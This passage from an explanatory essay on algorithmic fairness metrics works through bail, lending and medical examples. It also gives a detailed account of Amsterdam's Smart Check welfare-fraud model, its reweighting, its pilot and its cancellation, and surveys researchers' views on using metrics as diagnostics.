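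There are other objections to the conclusion. Rearrest data exclude crimes that police never solve, and the calculation leaves out the risk that a defendant will flee. It also gives an arrested person's suffering the same weight as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson think the presumption of innocence requires this equal weighting, but they admit the contrary intuition is strong and suspect courts discount the suffering of people they jail.

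Their argument doesn't contradict the simulation. A model may be better than judges at choosing whom to jail even if courts should jail almost nobody. But the two papers support very different policies, and the standard fairness definitions don't help choose between them. A court that jails everyone has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero in every group, and a court that releases everyone has the reverse. Both satisfy error-rate parity and demographic parity. Calibrated scores stay calibrated wherever the court puts its threshold. Predictive parity would rule out jailing everyone only if base rates differed.

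A metric could include the harm of each wrongful detention, and the welfare-based criteria that some fairness researchers prefer do something similar. But someone must first decide how bad a month in jail is compared with an assault, and comparing one group with another doesn't settle that. Someone who rejects preventive detention altogether, as Green does, won't accept any trade-off between the two harms.

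Evidence on the effects of leniency is more useful for this dispute. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Legislators can disagree about whether the reduction in detention justified these increases, but they know roughly how large each effect was.

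### When a loan does harm

Bail decisions take something away from people, and a loan can also leave a borrower worse off, because defaulting lowers their credit score. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built a simple model to find out when a fairness definition helps a disadvantaged group once this drop in credit score is counted.

If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in their score is

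expected change = p × (gain from repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss from defaulting)

Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if p is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits only if p is above 80%. Group A is the disadvantaged group:

| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants, per 100 | Group B applicants, per 100 | Bank's average profit per loan | Borrower's average score change |
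| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20 | 90 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 0 | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

With no fairness requirement, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 20% of Group A and 90% of Group B. Group A's average score, including people who get no loan, rises by 10.5 points.

Now a regulator imposes demographic parity, so the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable rate is 40%. Up to that point, each extra loan in Group A loses the bank 0.25, while the matching loan in Group B earns it 0.5. Beyond it, each extra loan in Group A loses 1.5, which is more than the matching loan in Group B earns. Group A's average score rises by 14.25 points because the bank now lends to the people with a 75% chance of repaying, whom it used to refuse even though the loans were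 good for them.

If Group B is four times as large, every extra loan in Group A allows the bank to make four more in Group B, which together earn 2 units. That more than covers the 1.5 units it loses on the Group A loan, so the bank raises the common rate to 90%. Of every 100 people in Group A, it now lends to 50 who are as likely to default as to repay, and the group's average score falls by 4.5 points.

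With these numbers, parity leaves Group A better off than no rule if the common rate is between 20% and 50%. Between 50% and 78%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than without the rule. Above 78%, it falls. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that the same three regions exist in general, and that equal opportunity can also help or harm. Without a fairness rule, the bank can't lower a group's average score, as long as it needs a higher chance of repayment to make a profit than the borrower needs for their score to rise on average. When they applied the model to real credit-score data, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers if a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, but not if it cost ten times as much. A bank with more to lose lends less to everyone, so it also lends to fewer Black applicants under parity.

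They also found that parity is more likely to help if the scores underestimate how often the disadvantaged group repays. In that case, the bank is refusing people who would benefit from a loan, and a rule that makes it lend more to the group corrects part of the mistake.

A metric could compare later credit scores instead of loan approvals, which works well in lending because credit bureaus keep records over time. But to choose a lending rule in advance, the bank or regulator needs to know how much a loan changes a borrower's score, and the usual fairness metrics don't estimate that. The model also covers only one round of lending and leaves out whether people who are refused a loan stop applying, and whether the bank changes its products in response to the rule.

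### Equality by making someone worse off

When the groups were equal in size, the bank met the parity rule partly by refusing 50 of the 90 best borrowers in Group B. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group, or everyone, worse off. They argue that many fairness methods level down and that developers rarely do the analysis needed to justify it.

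Medicine provides the clearest cases. Suppose a tool detects an illness in 90% of the patients who have it in Group B but only 70% in Group A. The hospital wants equal detection rates but doesn't know how to improve the tool for Group A. It can instead discard two in every nine of Group B's flags at random, which lowers detection there to 70%. The tool then satisfies equal opportunity, but 20 more of every 100 ill patients in Group B go undiagnosed, and no ill patient in Group A is more likely to be diagnosed. Pleiss and colleagues similarly withheld the model's predictions for a random share of one group to equalise an error rate while keeping scores calibrated.

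Equal opportunity permits this because it looks only at the difference between the two rates, which is zero whether the tool detects 90% of cases in both groups or none. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead. With a minimum of 80%, the hospital could leave Group B alone and lower the threshold for Group A until the tool caught 80% of cases there. For 100 ill patients in each group, the results would be:

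| | Detected in Group A | Detected in Group B | Gap | Ill patients missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tool | 70 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Equal detection by discarding flags | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Minimum of 80% | 80 | 90 | 10 | 30 |

The middle row is the only one that satisfies the fairness definition, and it is the worst for ill patients.

Levelling down isn't always wrong. A college with a fixed number of places can't admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another, and the people who lose places may have had an unfair advantage. But diagnosing one patient doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed, so the patients in Group B lose their diagnoses without anyone else benefiting.

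A better metric addresses this problem more directly than it does the others that arise after scoring. The hospital can check a minimum rate with the same data it used to check for equality, without surveying people about liberty or forecasting anyone's credit score. It must still choose the minimum and accept more false alarms in Group A. That may be a minor harm if a false alarm leads to a second blood test, but if it leads to surgery, the hospital would do better to pay for a test that works on Group A.

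## What happened when Amsterdam built a welfare check to be fair by definition?

COMPAS and the hospital tool were already in use when outsiders tested them for fairness. Amsterdam's welfare department instead chose a fairness definition and adjusted a model called Smart Check until it roughly satisfied that definition, before using it to sort real applications. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, access to its work, so the case is unusually well documented.

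According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, privacy law prevented the city from giving the journalists applicants' records. To check the city's results, Lighthouse wrote tests, which city staff ran on the real data before sending back totals. Lighthouse therefore had to trust the staff to some extent. The staff also couldn't reproduce all of their earlier work, including the original split between training and test data, though Lighthouse found that the results were substantively the same.

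### The model and its training data

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed during the investigation. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

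The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first sorting. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and the city's aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

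Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows staff how much each piece of information adds to a score. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features like postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

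The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on such records could learn the caseworkers' past biases. If they had been too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn that people in that group made more errors. As with arrest records, a metric based on the same labels would not reveal the mistake.

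### Four metrics, two verdicts

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the number of people in the group. Dividing by group size keeps a large group from looking badly treated just because it is large. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for people who build the city's models, recommends comparing false positives when the intervention itself does harm. For systems that hand out help, it recommends comparing false negatives, because people are harmed when the system misses them.

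The main alternative was the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (one minus the PPV). The city rejected it because it thought the measure focused too much on the efficiency of the predictions and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

Lighthouse published four metrics for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
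| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags, out of all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share (wrong flags, out of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate (wrong flags, out of people not worth investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

An auditor who compared flag rates, as demographic parity requires, would conclude that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. An auditor who compared false discovery rates would conclude that it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. Even metrics that show a gap in the same direction differ on its size. The rate of wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants was 1.3 times the rate for Dutch applicants when measured by the city's chosen metric, and 1.7 times when measured by the false positive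 rate.

Both metrics start from the same number of wrong flags but divide it by different totals. The published figures imply that, by the city's labels, 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. The model wrongly flagged 137 of the other 530 Dutch applicants and 177 of the other 403 non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the 177 wrong flags to 137, it would have satisfied its own definition. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

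So the definition makes sense if what matters is how much wrongful investigation each community bears. It does less for a non-Dutch applicant with flawless paperwork, who would still be almost a third more likely to come under suspicion than a Dutch applicant whose paperwork was also flawless. Like equal opportunity, the definition also sets no limit on the burden, so a model that wrongly flagged 20% of every group would satisfy it just as well as one that wrongly flagged 2%.

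### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same kind of check on its caseworkers and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

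To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and less to non-Western ones. Among cases that had not merited investigation, it did the reverse. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 45 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases merited investigation. If each of the 45 counts as about 1.17 cases and each of the 60 as 0.875, both add up to 52.5. Similar adjustments bring the remaining cases to 47.5 in each group. In the weighted data, nationality is no longer linked to whether a case was labeled as meriting investigation. Nationality wasn't one of the model's 15 features, but features correlated with it now have less influence on the score.

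This worked in testing. The false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the later pilot, told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that reweighting widened the gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

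Lighthouse compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That goes further than the incompatibility result, which shows only that certain metrics can't all be equal at once when base rates differ. Better predictions can narrow several gaps together. Suppose the first model had made half as many wrong flags in each group and kept all of its correct ones:

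| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First model | Half as many wrong flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |

All four gaps shrink, though none disappears. Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it is more likely to move errors from one group to another. That is a reason to expect trade-offs from reweighting, but it doesn't mean every improvement has to make something else worse.

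### The pilot

Before the pilot, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The city also listed Smart Check on the government's public Algorithm Register. In the entry, titled *Researchworthiness*, it claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and now marks the algorithm as out of use, but the entry still contains these claims.

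Accounts of the pilot differ on when it took place and what the caseworkers did. It ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, from April to July according to the register, and from April to August according to the City of Amsterdam's project page. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register, an enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating, which is different from independently sorting all the applications. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison with caseworkers relies on their results with earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot.

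The model scored nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. Lighthouse reported that investigations rose, although the city had built the model to reduce them, and that the chance that a flagged application was worth investigating barely changed from the manual process. The disparities also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

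The city's project page conflicts with Lighthouse's account by describing the model's performance more favorably. It reports that in the final evaluation, at the end of 2023, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse found clear disparities, but by either account the pilot failed to show that the model was fair.

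Lighthouse thinks the extra investigations came from a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The training data help to explain why. If half the cases in the training data merit investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applicants merit it, and their cases otherwise resemble the training data, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096, which is a chance of roughly 9%. The model would then be flagging people who were very unlikely to have done anything wrong.

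The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting might have overcorrected if the differences in the old cases were smaller among new applicants. Chance might also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and take two invented rates of wrongful flagging. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. At 20%, the numbers would be 176 and 144, and such a gap would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. A pilot of this size can detect a large disparity, but it can easily leave a moderate one in doubt.

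De Koning says the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about another year to test and refine it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's end to autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's longer account and the city both give November 2023. The council endorsed the decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

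### What the Participation Council objected to

The people Smart Check would score had a formal voice in the project through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the analysts ran the first model, the council advised the city to stop.

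The council gave three main reasons. First, the model used variables such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of possible fraud. Second, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3% and thought this too small to justify processing so much personal data about every applicant. Third, it objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

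In response to the first objection, the city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and reduced the number of variables overall. A fairness metric could have been relevant here, but the council objected to using age as an input, which can be wrong even if error rates are equal across age groups.

No result from the bias analysis could have resolved the other two objections. Even if every group in the pilot had had the same false positive share, the city would still have been running every applicant's data through a model to find problems in a small minority of cases. The 3% figure is open to dispute, since Smart Check looked for incorrect applications and not only fraudulent ones, but that dispute is about whether the check was worth the burden on applicants. Equal error rates also would not have given anyone a vote. Members of the elected city council learned of the project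 only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. They had some reason to be afraid. In the childcare benefits scandal, a national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants. But de Koning may well be right that no version of the model would have satisfied the members, since two of their objections applied to all of them.

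### Did the metric fail, or did it work?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, thinks the city addressed the wrong question. He grants that it did a bias test, a human rights assessment and everything else that advocates of "responsible AI" recommend. But in his view, it still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doesn't think it is legitimate to use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

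De Zwart also objected that even if the reweighting removed the disparity between migrants and other applicants, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The city overlooked the parents whom Lighthouse found, for example. Checking every combination of traits isn't practical with so few people. Four yes-or-no traits would split the pilot's 1,600 applicants into 16 groups of 100 on average. If the model wrongly flagged ten people in one group and fourteen in another, an auditor couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance.

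On the opposite reading, the metric served its purpose. The city decided in advance what would count as unfair, tested the model in use, found that it couldn't show the model was fair, and stopped before many people were affected. Other governments have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse found that model biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

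The record partly supports both readings. Groot Wassink explained his decision by saying he couldn't have justified a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias", so the measurements clearly mattered. But by Lighthouse's account, the model had also failed to reduce investigations, and the city might have dropped it for that reason alone. The metric's value was more doubtful earlier, when the reweighted model passed in testing and the team treated this as permission to continue. That result didn't hold up with new applicants, and the useful evidence came from measuring again once the model was in use.

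After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. If a disparity was a good reason to stop the model, it was also a reason to worry about the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds the return to caseworkers difficult to accept, because many of de Zwart's concerns about layered biases apply to them as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, and points out that nobody tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

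Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the manual process discriminates and says the council always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of the people they served. They considered these problems more important than the choice between two ways of picking suspects. IJmker recalls talking with a colleague about spending the money on more staff who could contact people personally.

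The city has since announced some changes of this kind. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, it promises lower fines, a sharper distinction between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, and shorter repayment periods for debts that people ran up unintentionally. These are structural responses in Green's sense, because they reduce the harm that follows from a decision without changing how the city picks people to investigate.

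The same letter acknowledges that the city can't prevent bias entirely, because everyone has biases, and announces a pilot to find out how much they affect enforcement. Staff would still check people when something looked suspicious, but would also check others at random. The random checks would let the city estimate how many errors it misses among people who don't seem suspicious, and whether it misses more in some groups than in others. Neither the project page nor the register entry gives a result from them. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

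## What do fairness researchers say the metrics are good for?

Amsterdam first used its fairness metric as a target while building Smart Check, then used it to check how the model treated new applicants. Checking proved more useful, and many fairness researchers defend the metrics mainly for that purpose.

### Diagnostics and constraints

Narayanan is now one of the field's critics, but he also wrote a textbook on it, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. They consider error-rate parity meaningful, but see every fairness metric as at best a diagnostic. In their view, a gap can alert people that the whole decision process may be discriminatory, but people should not treat closing it as a constraint the system has to satisfy.

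Developers have three main ways to impose such a constraint, according to *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022). They can alter the training data, as Amsterdam did, build the condition into the learning process, or adjust the finished model. There is still little guidance on which technique suits which context. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

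In the benefits office example, the tool wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in Group A whose paperwork is correct, and 60 of the 800 in Group B. If the office treats equal false positive rates as a constraint, one way to comply is to wrongly flag 180 more people in Group B. If it treats the gap as a diagnostic, someone reads the 150 forms to find out why they were flagged. Suppose 90 were flagged because the person has two part-time jobs and the tool counts a second employer as a sign of a mistake. If the office can drop that rule without missing real errors, Group A's false positive rate falls from 30% to 12%. The tool still fails the definition, since Group B's rate is 7.5%, but 90 fewer people are investigated needlessly.

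A definition can also be a poor target because it leaves out people who never reach the decision. Suppose staff are so rude to Group B that a random half of its applicants give up. The tool now flags 100 people in that group instead of 200, but its flag rate, error rates and PPV stay the same, so it satisfies the same definitions as before.

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups, and can leave every group worse off. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also identifies constraints that make some subgroups significantly worse off. He still wants to measure unfairness, but as a first step, before finding its source and trying to fix it.

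People can ignore a diagnostic, whereas a constraint takes effect once a developer has written it into the code. A diagnostic helps only if someone investigates and has the power to act, and that person often won't be the developer. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the same textbook, says that only a small fraction of the fairness interventions society needs translate into technical fixes.

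*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs Narayanan's essay with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face. According to the volume's editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Mitchell thinks that making algorithms fair is morally important but impossible in principle, and that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". This view is compatible with using metrics as diagnostics, because an aim that nobody can fully reach can still guide improvements, but it doesn't support a vendor's claim that a product is fair.

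### Is an algorithm easier to examine than a person?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are known for arguing that algorithms are easier to examine than people. For example, an auditor with access to a scoring tool can rerun every application an office received last year with only the applicant's surname changed. A caseworker can't judge an application afresh in that way, and she may not know why it struck her as suspicious. Ito notes in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that three of the four wrote a series of papers supporting the use of algorithms in decisions. Narayanan partly agrees with their argument. He says bias is relatively straightforward to quantify in a centralised, automated system, compared with traditional systems in which many people decide separately and leave poor records.

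The evidence from deployed systems supports a qualified version of the argument. Amsterdam measured bias in both its caseworkers and its model, so human bias can be measured too, but the city could retrain only the model. Researchers traced the hospital tool's bias to the choice of cost as its target and could test what happened when they changed it, but only because they had unusually full access to the data. A vendor that keeps such data secret can make its tool harder to examine than a judge who rules in open court.

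Measurement can also draw attention to injustices that existed long before the algorithm. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, a 2020 paper that Narayanan quotes, Rediet Abebe and colleagues write that computing "can foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Alice Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, thinks that AI reflects just and unjust patterns in society. She is more interested in what people can learn from that reflection than in whether the human or the machine is fairer.

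This seems to have happened with COMPAS. Researchers kept arguing about whether unequal error rates matter, but Narayanan thinks the disparities ProPublica reported were enough to persuade the public. In the mid-to-late 2010s, the idea that algorithms can be biased went from a fringe view to a near consensus. He also thinks the attention had a downside, because companies could present the problem as one that technical adjustments would solve. Abebe has her own reservations about what the usual metrics reveal, which she set out with the economist Maximilian Kasy.

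### Measuring the effect on inequality

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, consider an employer who can predict perfectly which applicants will be productive enough to be worth their wage, and who hires exactly those people. The hiring satisfies predictive parity and error-rate parity, whatever made some applicants more productive than others. Under these standard definitions, the employer's goal is in effect the moral benchmark, and only departures from it count as unfair.

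They list three limitations of such definitions:

1. They accept any inequality that "merit" justifies, where merit means whatever the decision maker cares about.
2. They look only at treatment within the algorithm, and not at inequality in the wider population.
3. They compare groups and ignore inequality within each group.

Kasy and Abebe propose asking instead how the introduction of an algorithm changes inequality. This requires a second variable. Merit, M, is what the decision maker wants to predict, such as productivity. The outcome, Y, is what matters to the person, such as income. If W is 1 for people the employer hires and 0 for everyone else, then

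Y = W × (income if hired) + (1 − W) × (income if not hired)

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in Group A and 30 in Group B would be productive. The job pays €30,000, and anyone who doesn't get it earns €10,000 elsewhere. The employer replaces its managers' judgement with a perfect algorithm:

| | Managers | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hired from Group A | 50, all productive | 60, all productive |
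| Hired from Group B | 40, of whom 30 productive | 30, all productive |
| Average income, Group A | €20,000 | €22,000 |
| Average income, Group B | €18,000 | €16,000 |
| Gap | €2,000 | €6,000 |

An auditor who checked predictive parity would say that the managers favoured Group B, since only 75% of the people they hired from that group were productive, and that the algorithm corrected this. An auditor who measured the algorithm's effect on incomes would find that it had tripled the gap between the groups.

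The second auditor also has to choose what to measure. The employer hires 90 people either way, so 90 of the 200 applicants earn €30,000 and 110 earn €10,000. Any measure that ignores group membership therefore shows no change in inequality. Kasy and Abebe's approach still requires a value judgement, but makes it explicit. They express it as a "welfare weight", which is how much a measure counts an extra euro for each person. If the measure is average income, everyone has the same weight. If it is the average of income raised to the power γ, each person's weight is proportional to their income raised to the power γ − 1. With γ = 0.5, an extra euro for someone on €10,000 counts about 1.7 times as much as one for someone on €30,000.

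Kasy and Abebe also reverse the calculation to study power, asking how much weight each person would need to get for the actual decisions to be optimal. Suppose a job would raise one applicant's income by €20,000 and another's by only €10,000, because the second has better alternatives, and the employer hires the second. This is the best use of the job for the applicants only if a euro for the second counts at least twice as much as a euro for the first. The employer didn't choose these weights; it was maximising profit. They ask why the employer had the power to make that choice.

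The drawback of this approach is that an auditor has to estimate what would have happened to people under a different decision, which a hiring tool's records don't contain. What an employer wants may also conflict with what reduces inequality. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) studies the easier case in which the decision maker's own goal is to reduce inequality or improve social welfare.

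### Whose benefit, and which distribution?

Other researchers keep the comparison between groups but let the evaluator choose what to compare. In the framework of Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, the evaluator makes four choices:

1. How much each combination of decision and real outcome benefits or harms the person.
2. Which groups to compare.
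3. What, if anything, gives some people a stronger claim to the benefit than others, such as need or merit.
4. Which pattern of distribution is just. It might be equality, the best possible result for the worst-off group, extra weight for that group, or a minimum for everyone.

The standard definitions are special cases. Demographic parity assumes that a favourable decision is equally good for everyone, that everyone has the same claim to it, and that a just distribution is an equal one. Equal opportunity in lending instead assumes that only people who would repay a loan have a claim to one, and it leaves out what happens to everyone else. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) turns this into a procedure for developers, who define the benefit, the groups and the basis of people's claims, and then look up the matching definition.

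Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which these choices matter. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients serious side effects, which are more common in a minority group because clinical trials underrepresented it. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses 0.8 years if she has side effects and nothing otherwise. If p is her chance of avoiding side effects, she loses 0.8 × (1 − p) years on average with treatment, which is less than 0.4 only if p is above 50%.

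Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and each has a p of either 80% or 30%. In the majority group, 60 have the higher figure, compared with 20 in the minority group. Without a fairness rule, the hospital treats only those patients. Demographic parity requires it to treat the same number in each group:

| | Treated, majority | Treated, minority | Healthy years lost, majority | Healthy years lost, minority |
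| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness rule | 60 | 20 | 25.6 | 35.2 |
| Parity at 60% | 60 | 60 | 25.6 | 41.6 |
| Parity at 40% | 40 | 40 | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Parity at 20% | 20 | 20 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

If the hospital satisfies demographic parity by treating 60% of each group, it gives 40 more minority patients a drug that will probably do them more harm than good. If it treats 40% of each group, both groups are worse off than without the rule. Baumann and colleagues report that Lily Hu and Yiling Chen proved a more general result, that enforcing equality can make every group worse off.

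Baumann and colleagues suggest that the hospital should instead do as well as possible for the worst-off group, a principle that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. No choice of patients can get the minority group's loss below 35.2 years, so the hospital meets this standard without any fairness rule. But the hospital also meets the standard in the last row, where it withholds the drug from 40 majority patients who would benefit, which helps nobody. Only the worst-off group's loss counts under this principle, and it is 35.2 years either way. Giving extra weight to the worst-off group while still counting the other one would rule out the last row. So even when the formula includes welfare, the choice of pattern can determine whether levelling down is acceptable.

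The framework has other limits, several of which Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. It compares group averages, which can hide large differences within a group. It doesn't cover theories such as Robert Nozick's, in which justice depends on how people acquired what they own. It also requires someone to put numbers on the harms, which is difficult outside simple examples.

Narayanan raises a deeper problem, which he takes from *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract and then find the policy that fits, because they discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. A doctor who sincerely says she wants the best for the worst-off group may change her mind when she sees the last row of the table. Narayanan suggests letting people settle their goals while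 they build and evaluate the model. The framework can help with this if they treat its four choices as open to revision.

### Is a richer formula still formal?

Green calls fairness formal when it concerns equal treatment at the moment of decision, and a formula that includes welfare can still be formal in this sense. Every row of the hospital table concerns who should get the drug, and none changes why minority patients have more side effects or how bad those side effects are.

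The example supports his argument. Suppose better care reduced the loss from side effects from 0.8 years to 0.5. Treatment would then be worthwhile for anyone with a p above 20%, so the hospital could treat everyone. The minority group would lose 30 years in total, less than under any way of choosing patients for the original treatment, and the majority group would lose 20. Improving care would be a structural response in Green's sense. Recruiting more minority patients into clinical trials would be a response that acts at an earlier stage.

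But the same formula that compared the rows also measured how much the reform would help. A richer metric remains formal if the evaluator uses it only to compare ways of selecting people. Including changes to the institution among the options makes it much more useful to a reformer, though she has to think of those changes herself.

Narayanan criticises fairness metrics but wants more calculations of this kind. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by spending money on reaching more people than on better predicting who needs help most. Baumann worked on a tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer rental assistance proactively. In that case, deciding what the prediction is for and what to do with it comes before any comparison of error rates.

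### Disparities that led to changes

If the metrics are good diagnostics, people should sometimes find a disparity and fix it. Narayanan gives three examples: Amazon abandoned its résumé screener, British police changed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool they used in custody decisions, and Facebook introduced a "Variance Reduction System" to address discrimination in how it targets adverts. He also points to a 2025 external evaluation by Imana and colleagues that gives reason for caution about Facebook's success.

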